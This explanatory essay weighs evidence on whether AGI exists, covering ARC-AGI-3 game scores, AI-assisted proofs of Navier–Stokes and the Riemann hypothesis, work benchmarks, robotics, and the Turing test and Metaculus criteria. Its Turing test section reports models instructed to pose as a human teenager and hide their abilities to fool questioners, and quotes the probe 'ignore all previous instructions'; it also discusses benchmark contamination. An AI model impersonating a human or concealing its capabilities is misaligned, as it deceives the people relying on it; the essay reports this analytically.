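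Since Astra's launch, the makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, have reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the public games with ordinary tools, such as searching files and running short programs. Their software logged every grid so that Opus 5 could look up earlier ones. ARC Prize had scored the same model at 30.2% on its private games, which outsiders can't run themselves, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap that large suggests that poor record-keeping was holding Opus 5 back as well.

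Under Chollet's rule, the Provider Adapter's memory is part of the system. The 99.9% score is therefore more relevant to whether an AGI has existed, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals. The candidate AGI is then Astra together with its stored reasoning, so evidence about its other abilities should come from the same combination.

### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who finished the level.

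Once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that models that solved a game would still need many more moves than people to explore it.

In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, in which one line might record the turn and the player's position, inventory and direction. In a separate trial with a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then others to handle fights and moving guards, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra thus builds a model of how things work and corrects it, at least in these small game worlds, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs only repeat patterns from text.

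Counting moves favours a machine in one way, because Astra can, without lowering its score, consider a great many possible moves before making one, while a person with 20 minutes can't. Astra needs less experience of a game than most people do, but its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It gives these reasons:

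- It made clear when it released the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI.
- The games have a narrow scope and a fixed format.
- The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite way to win. Most real problems have neither feature.

ARC Prize described the gap between AI and people as a moving target from the start, but when it published its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra has since closed the gap that the data showed. People who deny that AGI exists can no longer cite ARC-AGI-3 as a test where machines fail and people succeed. Their best remaining example is probably learning that lasts.

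### Notes and lasting learning

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can use a lesson from level 1 in level 6 of the same game. It doesn't test whether the player would still know the rules a week later, or whether playing 50 games makes the next one easier. People would normally remember something of a game the following week, but Astra's score provides no evidence that Astra would.

A system can retain a lesson by storing text and reading it again later, which leaves the model unchanged. Further training can also change the model's weights, so that it responds differently without looking anything up. Stored text is like a chess manual that a beginner consults, whereas an experienced player relies mostly on what they have learned from practice.

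Notes are easy to write and correct, but they hold only what someone has put into words, and the model has to find and read them each time. Changing the weights avoids that, but the same weights support many skills, so training on a new task can damage skills the model already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Letting models keep notes and earlier reasoning had large effects. OpenAI found that retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced only a sixth as much text. Neither Sol's weights nor Astra's changed between runs, so these models can learn a great deal during a task if the software keeps their work.

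Changing the weights has also worked, but in much narrower systems. The breakthrough in ARC Prize's 2024 competition, which used Chollet's original grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1), was test-time training, in which a model continues training during the test. The technique reached 53.5%. The 2025 winners used it with a small language model and scored 24% on a harder second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to those puzzles. The network then solved 44% of the test.

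A network can learn an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples by changing its weights. But Vakde's network learned everything in one session and can only do grid puzzles. An employee can learn the invoicing system in March and the new expenses policy in June without losing earlier skills. None of these results tests that kind of learning, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero. Keeping good notes may eventually be enough for it, but even a perfect score on 20-minute games wouldn't show this.

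Testers could check whether practice helps a system play unfamiliar games by giving it 50 new games in a row and letting it keep any notes or changes to its weights. A fresh copy would then play only the last ten. If the experienced system needed fewer moves than the copy on those ten, it would have learned something general about playing unfamiliar games. Testers could repeat the comparison a month later and check that the system hadn't become worse at anything else.

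### Whether training on similar puzzles explains the scores

There is a less flattering explanation of Astra's result. Developers may have trained their models on so many similar games that the private ones were no longer very unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the two older sets of puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. A company could do it by repeating a few steps:

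1. Ask a model to invent thousands of puzzles in the same style.
2. Have it try to solve them.
3. Check the answers automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

If a model trained on millions of puzzles, almost any new one would resemble something in its training data. ARC Prize's evidence of training on such puzzles comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The organisation's older puzzles represent each colour by a number, such as 3 for green. The test prompt mentioned neither the puzzles' name nor this code, but the model's reasoning used the right colours, so such puzzles were almost certainly in its training data.

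Small systems can score well through practice alone. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that trained only on these puzzles. It solved about 76% of the original public test set, although nobody would call it generally intelligent. On ARC-AGI-2, its score dropped to about 17%, and the score of Vakde's network dropped from 44% to 7%. Claude Opus 5's score dropped only from 97.5% to 90.4%, so it is less specialised than the small networks, unless Anthropic trained it heavily on both kinds of puzzle.

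ARC Prize keeps most of the new games private for this reason. Lukas Donkers, one of the designers, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AI companies could train on the private games if they leaked. Astra probably didn't just memorise solutions, because a model that remembered them would be unlikely to lose a third of its score when the harness discarded its reasoning. But a company could still train a model on imitations of the 25 public games, which might teach it general habits that work in such games.

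The best independent evidence concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the model's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle or guessed well rather than learned the rules by exploring. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

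Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result on an odd game might be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less. Opus 5 probably improved at unfamiliar games in general, and even more at games like ARC Prize's. Astra may follow the same pattern, but results from Opus 5 can't establish that.

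If a model had been trained on similar games, the result would show that developers can prepare a model for a new kind of task once they know what it looks like, which is a weaker claim than that the model can prepare itself. The result would still be meaningful, because many of the human testers had presumably played video games, and that experience must have helped them too.

Testers don't need to see the training data to tell whether a player is exploring or relying on familiar patterns. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends changing a task in controlled ways, sometimes keeping its underlying structure and sometimes altering it. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a tester could recolour and rotate everything but keep the rules the same, which shouldn't affect a player who has understood them. The tester could then restore the original appearance and change one rule, so that a key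 that used to push blocks now pulls them. A player that is exploring would notice after a move or two, whereas one that relies on familiar patterns would keep trying to push.

Testing a model on new games by designers unconnected with ARC Prize would be a broader check, as long as the games appear after the model finished training. A company could run the most direct experiment by training two copies of a model, one with puzzle games and one without, and publishing both scores.

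## Evidence from mathematics, paid work and physical tasks

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. There is much less evidence that any of them could do an ordinary job without supervision, and physical tasks such as driving and housework seem even harder for them. Both sides of the dispute can find support in these results because they disagree about how much a general intelligence must be able to do.

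### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. Professional mathematicians wrote its hardest set, Tier 4, to resemble research, but every problem has a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch now considers Tier 4 saturated, meaning that it is so easy for the best models that it can no longer distinguish between them.

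The people who wrote these problems already knew the answers. The automatic check covers only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a lucky guess or a flawed argument. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems. Open problems are better evidence in this respect, because nobody knows the answers and so a model can't have seen them.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

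The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations treat air or water as continuous and ignore the molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

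According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a fluid's motion can develop a singularity. The company's proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth outside force. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches, spinning faster as it shrinks, so its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. The official problem allows an outside force, so the proof counts as a solution, though it doesn't settle whether a viscous fluid can develop a singularity without such a force.

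The AI did most of the work on the proof itself. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than Astra. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet, and they sent each other 2.7 million messages. They had a proof after 88 hours. Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

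The agents were highly autonomous within the project, but OpenAI's staff chose the project and made other decisions that a research director might make. They started it after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas and share them between groups.

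Other mathematicians had already supplied much of the method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. The outside force in their version was not smooth enough to meet the official conditions. OpenAI's agents made a major advance on this approach by finding a way to make the force smooth.

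There is also a dispute over how much the agents worked out alone. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been using AI to work on similar problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The pair had solved a version for fluids without viscosity, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, though he calls the evidence circumstantial. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but concedes that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models.

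Mathematicians mostly think the proof is correct. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University confirms that the Lean code passed the computer's checks. But he and others found the 166-page paper almost impossible to learn from, because it doesn't distinguish the important steps from the routine ones. This is a small piece of evidence against the system's generality, since explaining a result to colleagues is also a cognitive task, and most mathematicians can do it far better.

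### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, making up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how far off that estimate can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

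Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers with a real part and an imaginary part. He proposed that wherever the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of the input is exactly ½.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had found a proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

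Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* uses Alpöge's note to describe how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics. That proof relied on a method from calculus that fails with whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced this method with a series of transformations, and Claude worked out how many steps the series needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

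This was more of a joint effort than the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*, the work took about six weeks, and Alpöge guided it throughout. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

An earlier attempt gives some idea of how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros are where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Three months later, with Alpöge guiding it, Claude helped to prove the result for all of them. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Alpöge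 may have used a newer model or far more computing time. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that his note doesn't identify the version. But Anthropic has not shown that Claude could have found the proof without an expert.

### How far the checking has gone

Nobody could read 17 million lines of code in a day, but computers could check them. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. They describe four checks in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

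1. Experts in number theory had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have substituted an easier problem without anyone noticing.
2. Dozens of people compiled his code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of his proof matched the statement in Mathlib exactly.
4. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

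The last check matters because Lean is software and could have bugs. A false proof would pass only if every checker had a fault that let it through. Two of the checkers also come with proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false argument.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another set of checks from the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the verdict came from the checkers themselves, and other mathematicians got the same result. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic also used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and that version passed Rubinstein's checks too.

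People do not yet fully understand the proof. Rubinstein's own guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, runs to 265 pages and still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. Two other accounts are over 1,100 pages each. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI did a significant part of the work on them and that they have not yet had a full independent human review. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert says that Alpöge's note reads as if "an insane person" wrote it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

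The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved after the announcement. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is weak evidence about whether the proof is right. By the end of November there was very strong evidence that the hypothesis was true and that Claude had contributed a great deal to proving it, but much less evidence about how Claude had contributed.

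### What the proofs add to the case for AGI

The two proofs make it harder to argue that LLMs can only repeat what they have read. Quattrociocchi and colleagues raised a weaker objection to earlier results, that LLMs search through known techniques and recombine them. Both proofs did build on older work. But the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Much of the best human mathematics would also count as mere recombination if a new connection did.

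The proofs add little evidence of AGI under some definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues already gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so a version that could also prove the Riemann hypothesis would still score 57% overall. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work, and very few people are paid to prove theorems.

These results also came from different systems. An unreleased OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, Astra did well on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, and an unspecified version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis. The unreleased model may well be the best candidate for an AGI, since OpenAI considers it much more capable than Astra. But outsiders can't test it on a range of tasks, such as a card game, a tax return and a week of office work.

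### Time horizons

The proof assistant Lean checks whether a proof is valid, so an AI agent can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Most paid work has no equivalent check. Errors in a set of accounts, for example, can go unnoticed for months. An employer therefore needs to know how often a system succeeds, as well as whether it can succeed at all.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon. Its researchers find out how long a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes skilled people, then have AI agents attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve to the results, which usually shows the success rate falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

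For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. METR would therefore expect it to fail one in five tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and Mythos might finish a 16-hour task in one hour. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and warned that they were not robust, so they aren't enough to tell whether Sol is better or worse than Mythos.

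The gap between the two horizons matters a good deal for paid work. METR's curve has roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls with length. If h is 16 hours and P is 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes, k is about 0.84, and the curve reaches 99% success only for tasks of about four minutes. The four-minute figure is illustrative, because the curve may not keep its shape at the extremes and some failures may come from faulty tasks. But it shows how a system can complete 16-hour tasks half the time and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised for an afternoon.

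Errors also compound. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of a project's ten stages right and never notices a mistake, its chance of getting all ten right is only about 11%. An agent that checks its work and goes back to fix mistakes could do much better, so good judgement about its own errors may be more useful to an employer than a longer time horizon.

### Whole jobs and single assignments

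OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a sales presentation. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. GPT-5.5 later reached 84.9%.

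These impressive results cover a wide range of work and support the claim that LLMs are general. But GDPval's tasks specify exactly what to produce and include the files the model needs. A lawyer also has to discover that the client has left something out, chase the missing document and decide to hold the brief until it arrives.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, comes closer to testing a whole job. Its 240 projects come from freelancers and include architectural plans, video editing and small computer games. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. A promotional video with a good script would still fail if the video file were corrupted. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. GDPval gave a very different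 impression of AI at nearly the same time.

The 2.5% result is more than a year old, so Astra or Claude might do better, but it shows that a high success rate on assignments is compatible with a very low one on projects. An argument for AGI that cites GDPval should therefore also include a recent system's results on complete projects.

Partial scores can hide the same gap. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on tasks done by operating a computer. Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim in ten steps and does everything except press "submit". It might get a partial score of 90% without having filed the claim. Partial scores help developers see where an agent went wrong, but full completions are the better measure for the charter's definition, because the human workers a system must outperform would normally finish the task.

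This evidence doesn't show that any system has met the charter's definition. GDPval tests the quality of work but hardly tests autonomy. METR's tasks take longer, but most of them are in software. Neither tests physical work, such as lifting a patient or fixing a pipe, which a plain reading of the charter includes. The results don't rule out that a current system outperforms people at most work done at a computer, because nobody has published a broad enough test of the newest models.

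Economic growth is a poor substitute for such a test, since it is only weak evidence for or against AGI. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to rearrange the machinery and the work. A company with a capable AI system may likewise need to change its procedures, insurance and contracts before the system makes much difference. Large economic effects wouldn't prove that AGI exists either, because technologies without intelligence can have them too, as the shipping container did in world trade.

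### Driving and housework

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk replied to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity." El Cronista (2026) notes that his reply didn't name the model or offer specific evidence. "Singularity" here means a hypothetical time when AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological progress.

Yann LeCun replied that this would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026). He pointed out that there is still no level-5 autonomous driving, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. Both men have a commercial interest in the argument, since Musk owns an AI company and LeCun has founded one to develop an alternative to LLMs.

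Level 5 is the top of a standard scale for automated driving. A level-5 car could drive anywhere and in any conditions a human driver could manage. A level-4 car also drives itself, but only in certain places or conditions. People who replied to LeCun objected that driverless taxis already carry passengers and drive better than people. Waymo's taxis lend this objection some support. They run with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, and had driven about 100 million miles this way by July 2025. By Waymo's own comparison, they had roughly 80% fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers.

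Waymo's taxis operate only in areas that the company has prepared for, so they don't refute LeCun. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix could probably manage a hire car in rural Portugal the next day. The taxis also provide little evidence that AGI exists. Waymo built its system for driving, which makes it closer to AlphaFold than to an AGI, and its skill can't make up for anything that Claude can't do.

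Another reply to LeCun was that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is fair, since a learner driver already knows what pedestrians are and roughly how fast a dog can run. But 17 years contains only about 100,000 waking hours, most of them not spent watching traffic. LeCun says developers have billions of hours of driving data, which would be more than 10,000 times as much. Unless evolution supplied nearly all of the difference, people learn to drive far more efficiently than these systems do. This counts heavily against the systems under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but hardly matters under a definition based only on what a system can do.

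Homes are difficult for robots because every home is different. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a wheeled robot with two arms had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, doing chores such as putting dishes in a sink. This shows some ability to cope with unfamiliar places, but the company acknowledged that the robot didn't always succeed. The 8-year-old in LeCun's example could do these chores and also work out where a missing shoe had gone.

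LeCun was arguing against claims of superintelligence, which are much stronger than claims of AGI. A system that is worse than a child at housework could still be an AGI under a definition that leaves out physical work, though it would be much less likely to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter.

### Whether one superhuman ability is enough

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but was not an AGI, so one superhuman ability is not enough to make a system an AGI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than a chess victory because it required several abilities. Claude had to use ideas from different parts of mathematics, follow a line of argument for weeks, and write millions of lines of code without an error that Lean would catch. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook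 humans "in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

But a task that is hard for people needn't require a wide range of abilities. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers in your head is harder than making a sandwich, yet a simple calculator program can do the multiplication and can't make the sandwich. Mathematics is also unusually suitable for AI because a computer can check the answers. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner can't run the day a thousand times and keep the best version.

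In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, as arguing that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. This is plausible, and computers can test the results of many useful tasks. In wedding planning, for example, a program can check that the guests fit in the room and the total is within the budget.

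However, Yudkowsky's argument is about what developers could do next with their methods. If Anthropic could train a future model to be superb at engineering, that wouldn't make the current Claude superb at engineering. A general method for producing skills is different from a system that already has general skills. The proof is therefore better evidence that an AGI may be coming than that one exists.

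### Whether one gap is enough to rule it out

Human ability is also uneven. Some people with face blindness can't recognise their own children in a photograph. People with dyscalculia struggle with simple sums but may write excellent novels. Some brilliant mathematicians have never learned to drive. Few people would conclude that any of them lack general intelligence, so a single gap doesn't rule it out in a machine either, unless the definition requires every ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues' does.

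Gaps in a system's abilities can be compared by how many other tasks each one prevents. Suppose a system is otherwise good at 100 varied office jobs. It might be unable to do three of them if it can't drive, but 80 if it can't remember on Thursday what its manager explained on Monday. The inability to drive is more obvious, but the poor memory makes the system far less general. Unreliability on long tasks is more like the poor memory, because it affects nearly every kind of work.

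The comparison with people is weaker evidence that current systems are AGI than it first appears, because a person with one serious gap is usually competent at most other things. An LLM that forgets what it learned last week, makes unpredictable mistakes and can't handle objects has several gaps, and the first two affect much of what it does. Each gap has a human parallel, but it's hard to think of a person who has all of them and can also prove the Riemann hypothesis.

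People also work around gaps in their abilities. A teacher with face blindness might learn to recognise pupils by their voices, their shoes and where they sit. Current systems do some of this. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes in ARC-AGI-3, though engineers at OpenAI supplied the memory that raised its score so much. A system that noticed it kept forgetting its manager's instructions, and found a reliable fix without help, would have a much better claim to general intelligence than one whose developers had to fix the problem in the next release.

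## Tests written down before the result was known

Someone who defines AGI after seeing what a new model can do may, without meaning to, choose a definition that gives the answer they already favour. Writing the test in advance prevents this. Alan Turing wrote one in 1950, the forecasting site Metaculus has published two since 2020, Marcus bet on one in 2024, and Microsoft and OpenAI put one in a contract. Some of these tests still measure the wrong thing.

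### The Turing test

In Turing's game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. The machine passes if questioners can't reliably tell. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 psychology students and 158 people they recruited online. They registered their hypotheses before they collected the data. Each game had three parties:

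1. A questioner opened two chats side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system.
2. The person and the system both tried to convince the questioner that they were human.
3. After five minutes at most, the questioner chose one of them as the human and gave a reason.

The table shows how often questioners chose the machine over the real person in 1,023 games. ELIZA is a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist.

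| System | Instructions | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Play a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Questioners guessing at random would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time. They picked it much less often, so they could tell some machines from people. They could not reliably tell GPT-4.5 or Llama from people when the models played a character, and Jones and Bergen conclude that both passed. Even with minimal instructions, GPT-4.5 met the threshold in Turing's prediction, because questioners identified the human only 64% of the time.

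The character was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. The instructions told the model to use slang, leave out full stops, keep most replies under five words and not claim to know much about the world. Critics could say the people who wrote these instructions deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", because developers could train a model to behave this way without instructions, and because adapting to instructions is part of what makes LLMs flexible.

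That is a fair point, but the instructions also made the test easier to pass, because a teenager who barely replies and claims to know little gives the questioner little to check. Questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre to see the reaction, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions".

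GPT-4.5's 73% is also suspicious. Questioners would choose a perfect imitation of a person only about half the time, so if they prefer the machine, they must be relying on the wrong clues. Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't win by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But if questioners judge mainly by style, a model that types more like their idea of a teenager can beat a real student who uses full stops.

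Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that someone was human. A machine that instantly answered a hard question about tax law would give itself away, so a very capable system has to hide its abilities to pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen say that the test measures how humanlike a system is and does not directly measure intelligence. It does cover social skills. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that IQ tests usually leave these out and AI benchmarks are even less likely to include them.

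Five minutes is also too short to reveal the weaknesses that critics care most about. It would help if the questioner talked to the same two parties again the next day and asked what they had discussed. Nearly any person would remember, but a model without lasting memory would have to guess.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus asks the public to forecast events and combines their answers. Its questions about AGI need precise conditions because someone eventually has to decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus (2023) defines a "weakly general AI" as a single system that meets four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet.

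| Condition for "weakly general AI" | Has any system met it separately? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Arguably, if GPT-4.5's five-minute result counts |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd puzzles, such as Winogrande | Yes, by 2022 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | The score, yes. The limit on training, not shown |
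| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | The rooms, yes. The time limit, not clearly |

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest, last held in 2019. No chatbot ever won its silver prize, which was for fooling the judges in text. The judges sometimes had 25 minutes for questioning, so a five-minute test with untrained questioners may not be "of the type" that Metaculus means.

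Winograd puzzles test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Language models with extra training on these puzzles scored above 90% years ago.

The other two conditions show how a test can become outdated. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in OpenAI's own 2023 tests, well above the required level. But LLMs train on much of the internet, where old exams are easy to find, so a developer would struggle to show that a model had trained on fewer than ten. Whoever wrote the condition seems to have had a different kind of system in mind.

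Montezuma's Revenge was famously hard for game-playing programs because the player has to do many things right before scoring any points. In 2018, OpenAI built a program that sometimes found all 24 rooms, but only after the equivalent of thousands of hours of play. An LLM might now do it much faster, partly because its training data includes guides to the game. The condition doesn't forbid this, though the test would then no longer measure how well a system explores.

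A single system has to meet all four conditions. Metaculus rules out connecting a chatbot to a separate game-playing program so that different parts meet different conditions. The system has to be unified enough, for example, to explain how it solved an SAT problem or to describe its progress while it plays a game. This matches the rule that evidence for an AGI has to concern a single system.

Metaculus has a harder question about the "first general AI system". A copy of it on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the standard as tasks that "at least some humans" can complete. The question again has four conditions, and one system has to meet them all.

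| Condition for the "first general AI system" | Has any system met it separately? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine | No known case |
| Control a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | No known case |
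| Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject | The average, yes. Every subject, doubtful |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem | Unclear, because developers now mostly report harder tests |

The MMLU condition relies on a test that contains errors. Gema and colleagues checked a sample of its virology questions in 2024 and found errors in 57%, including wrong answers in the official key. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore score below 75%. The condition is also too demanding for any one person. MMLU's creators estimated that specialists would average about 90% if each answered only the questions in their own field.

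In late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and 1,900 the second. In August 2025, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027, so the forecast moved 16 months later in less than a year.

This is possible even though models improved enormously in the same period, because the date depends on whichever condition takes longest to meet, and someone has to run the tests. Companies gain little from proving that their best model can play a 1984 video game and wasn't trained on old exam papers. The forecast may therefore depend as much on whether anyone will run the tests as on what systems can do.

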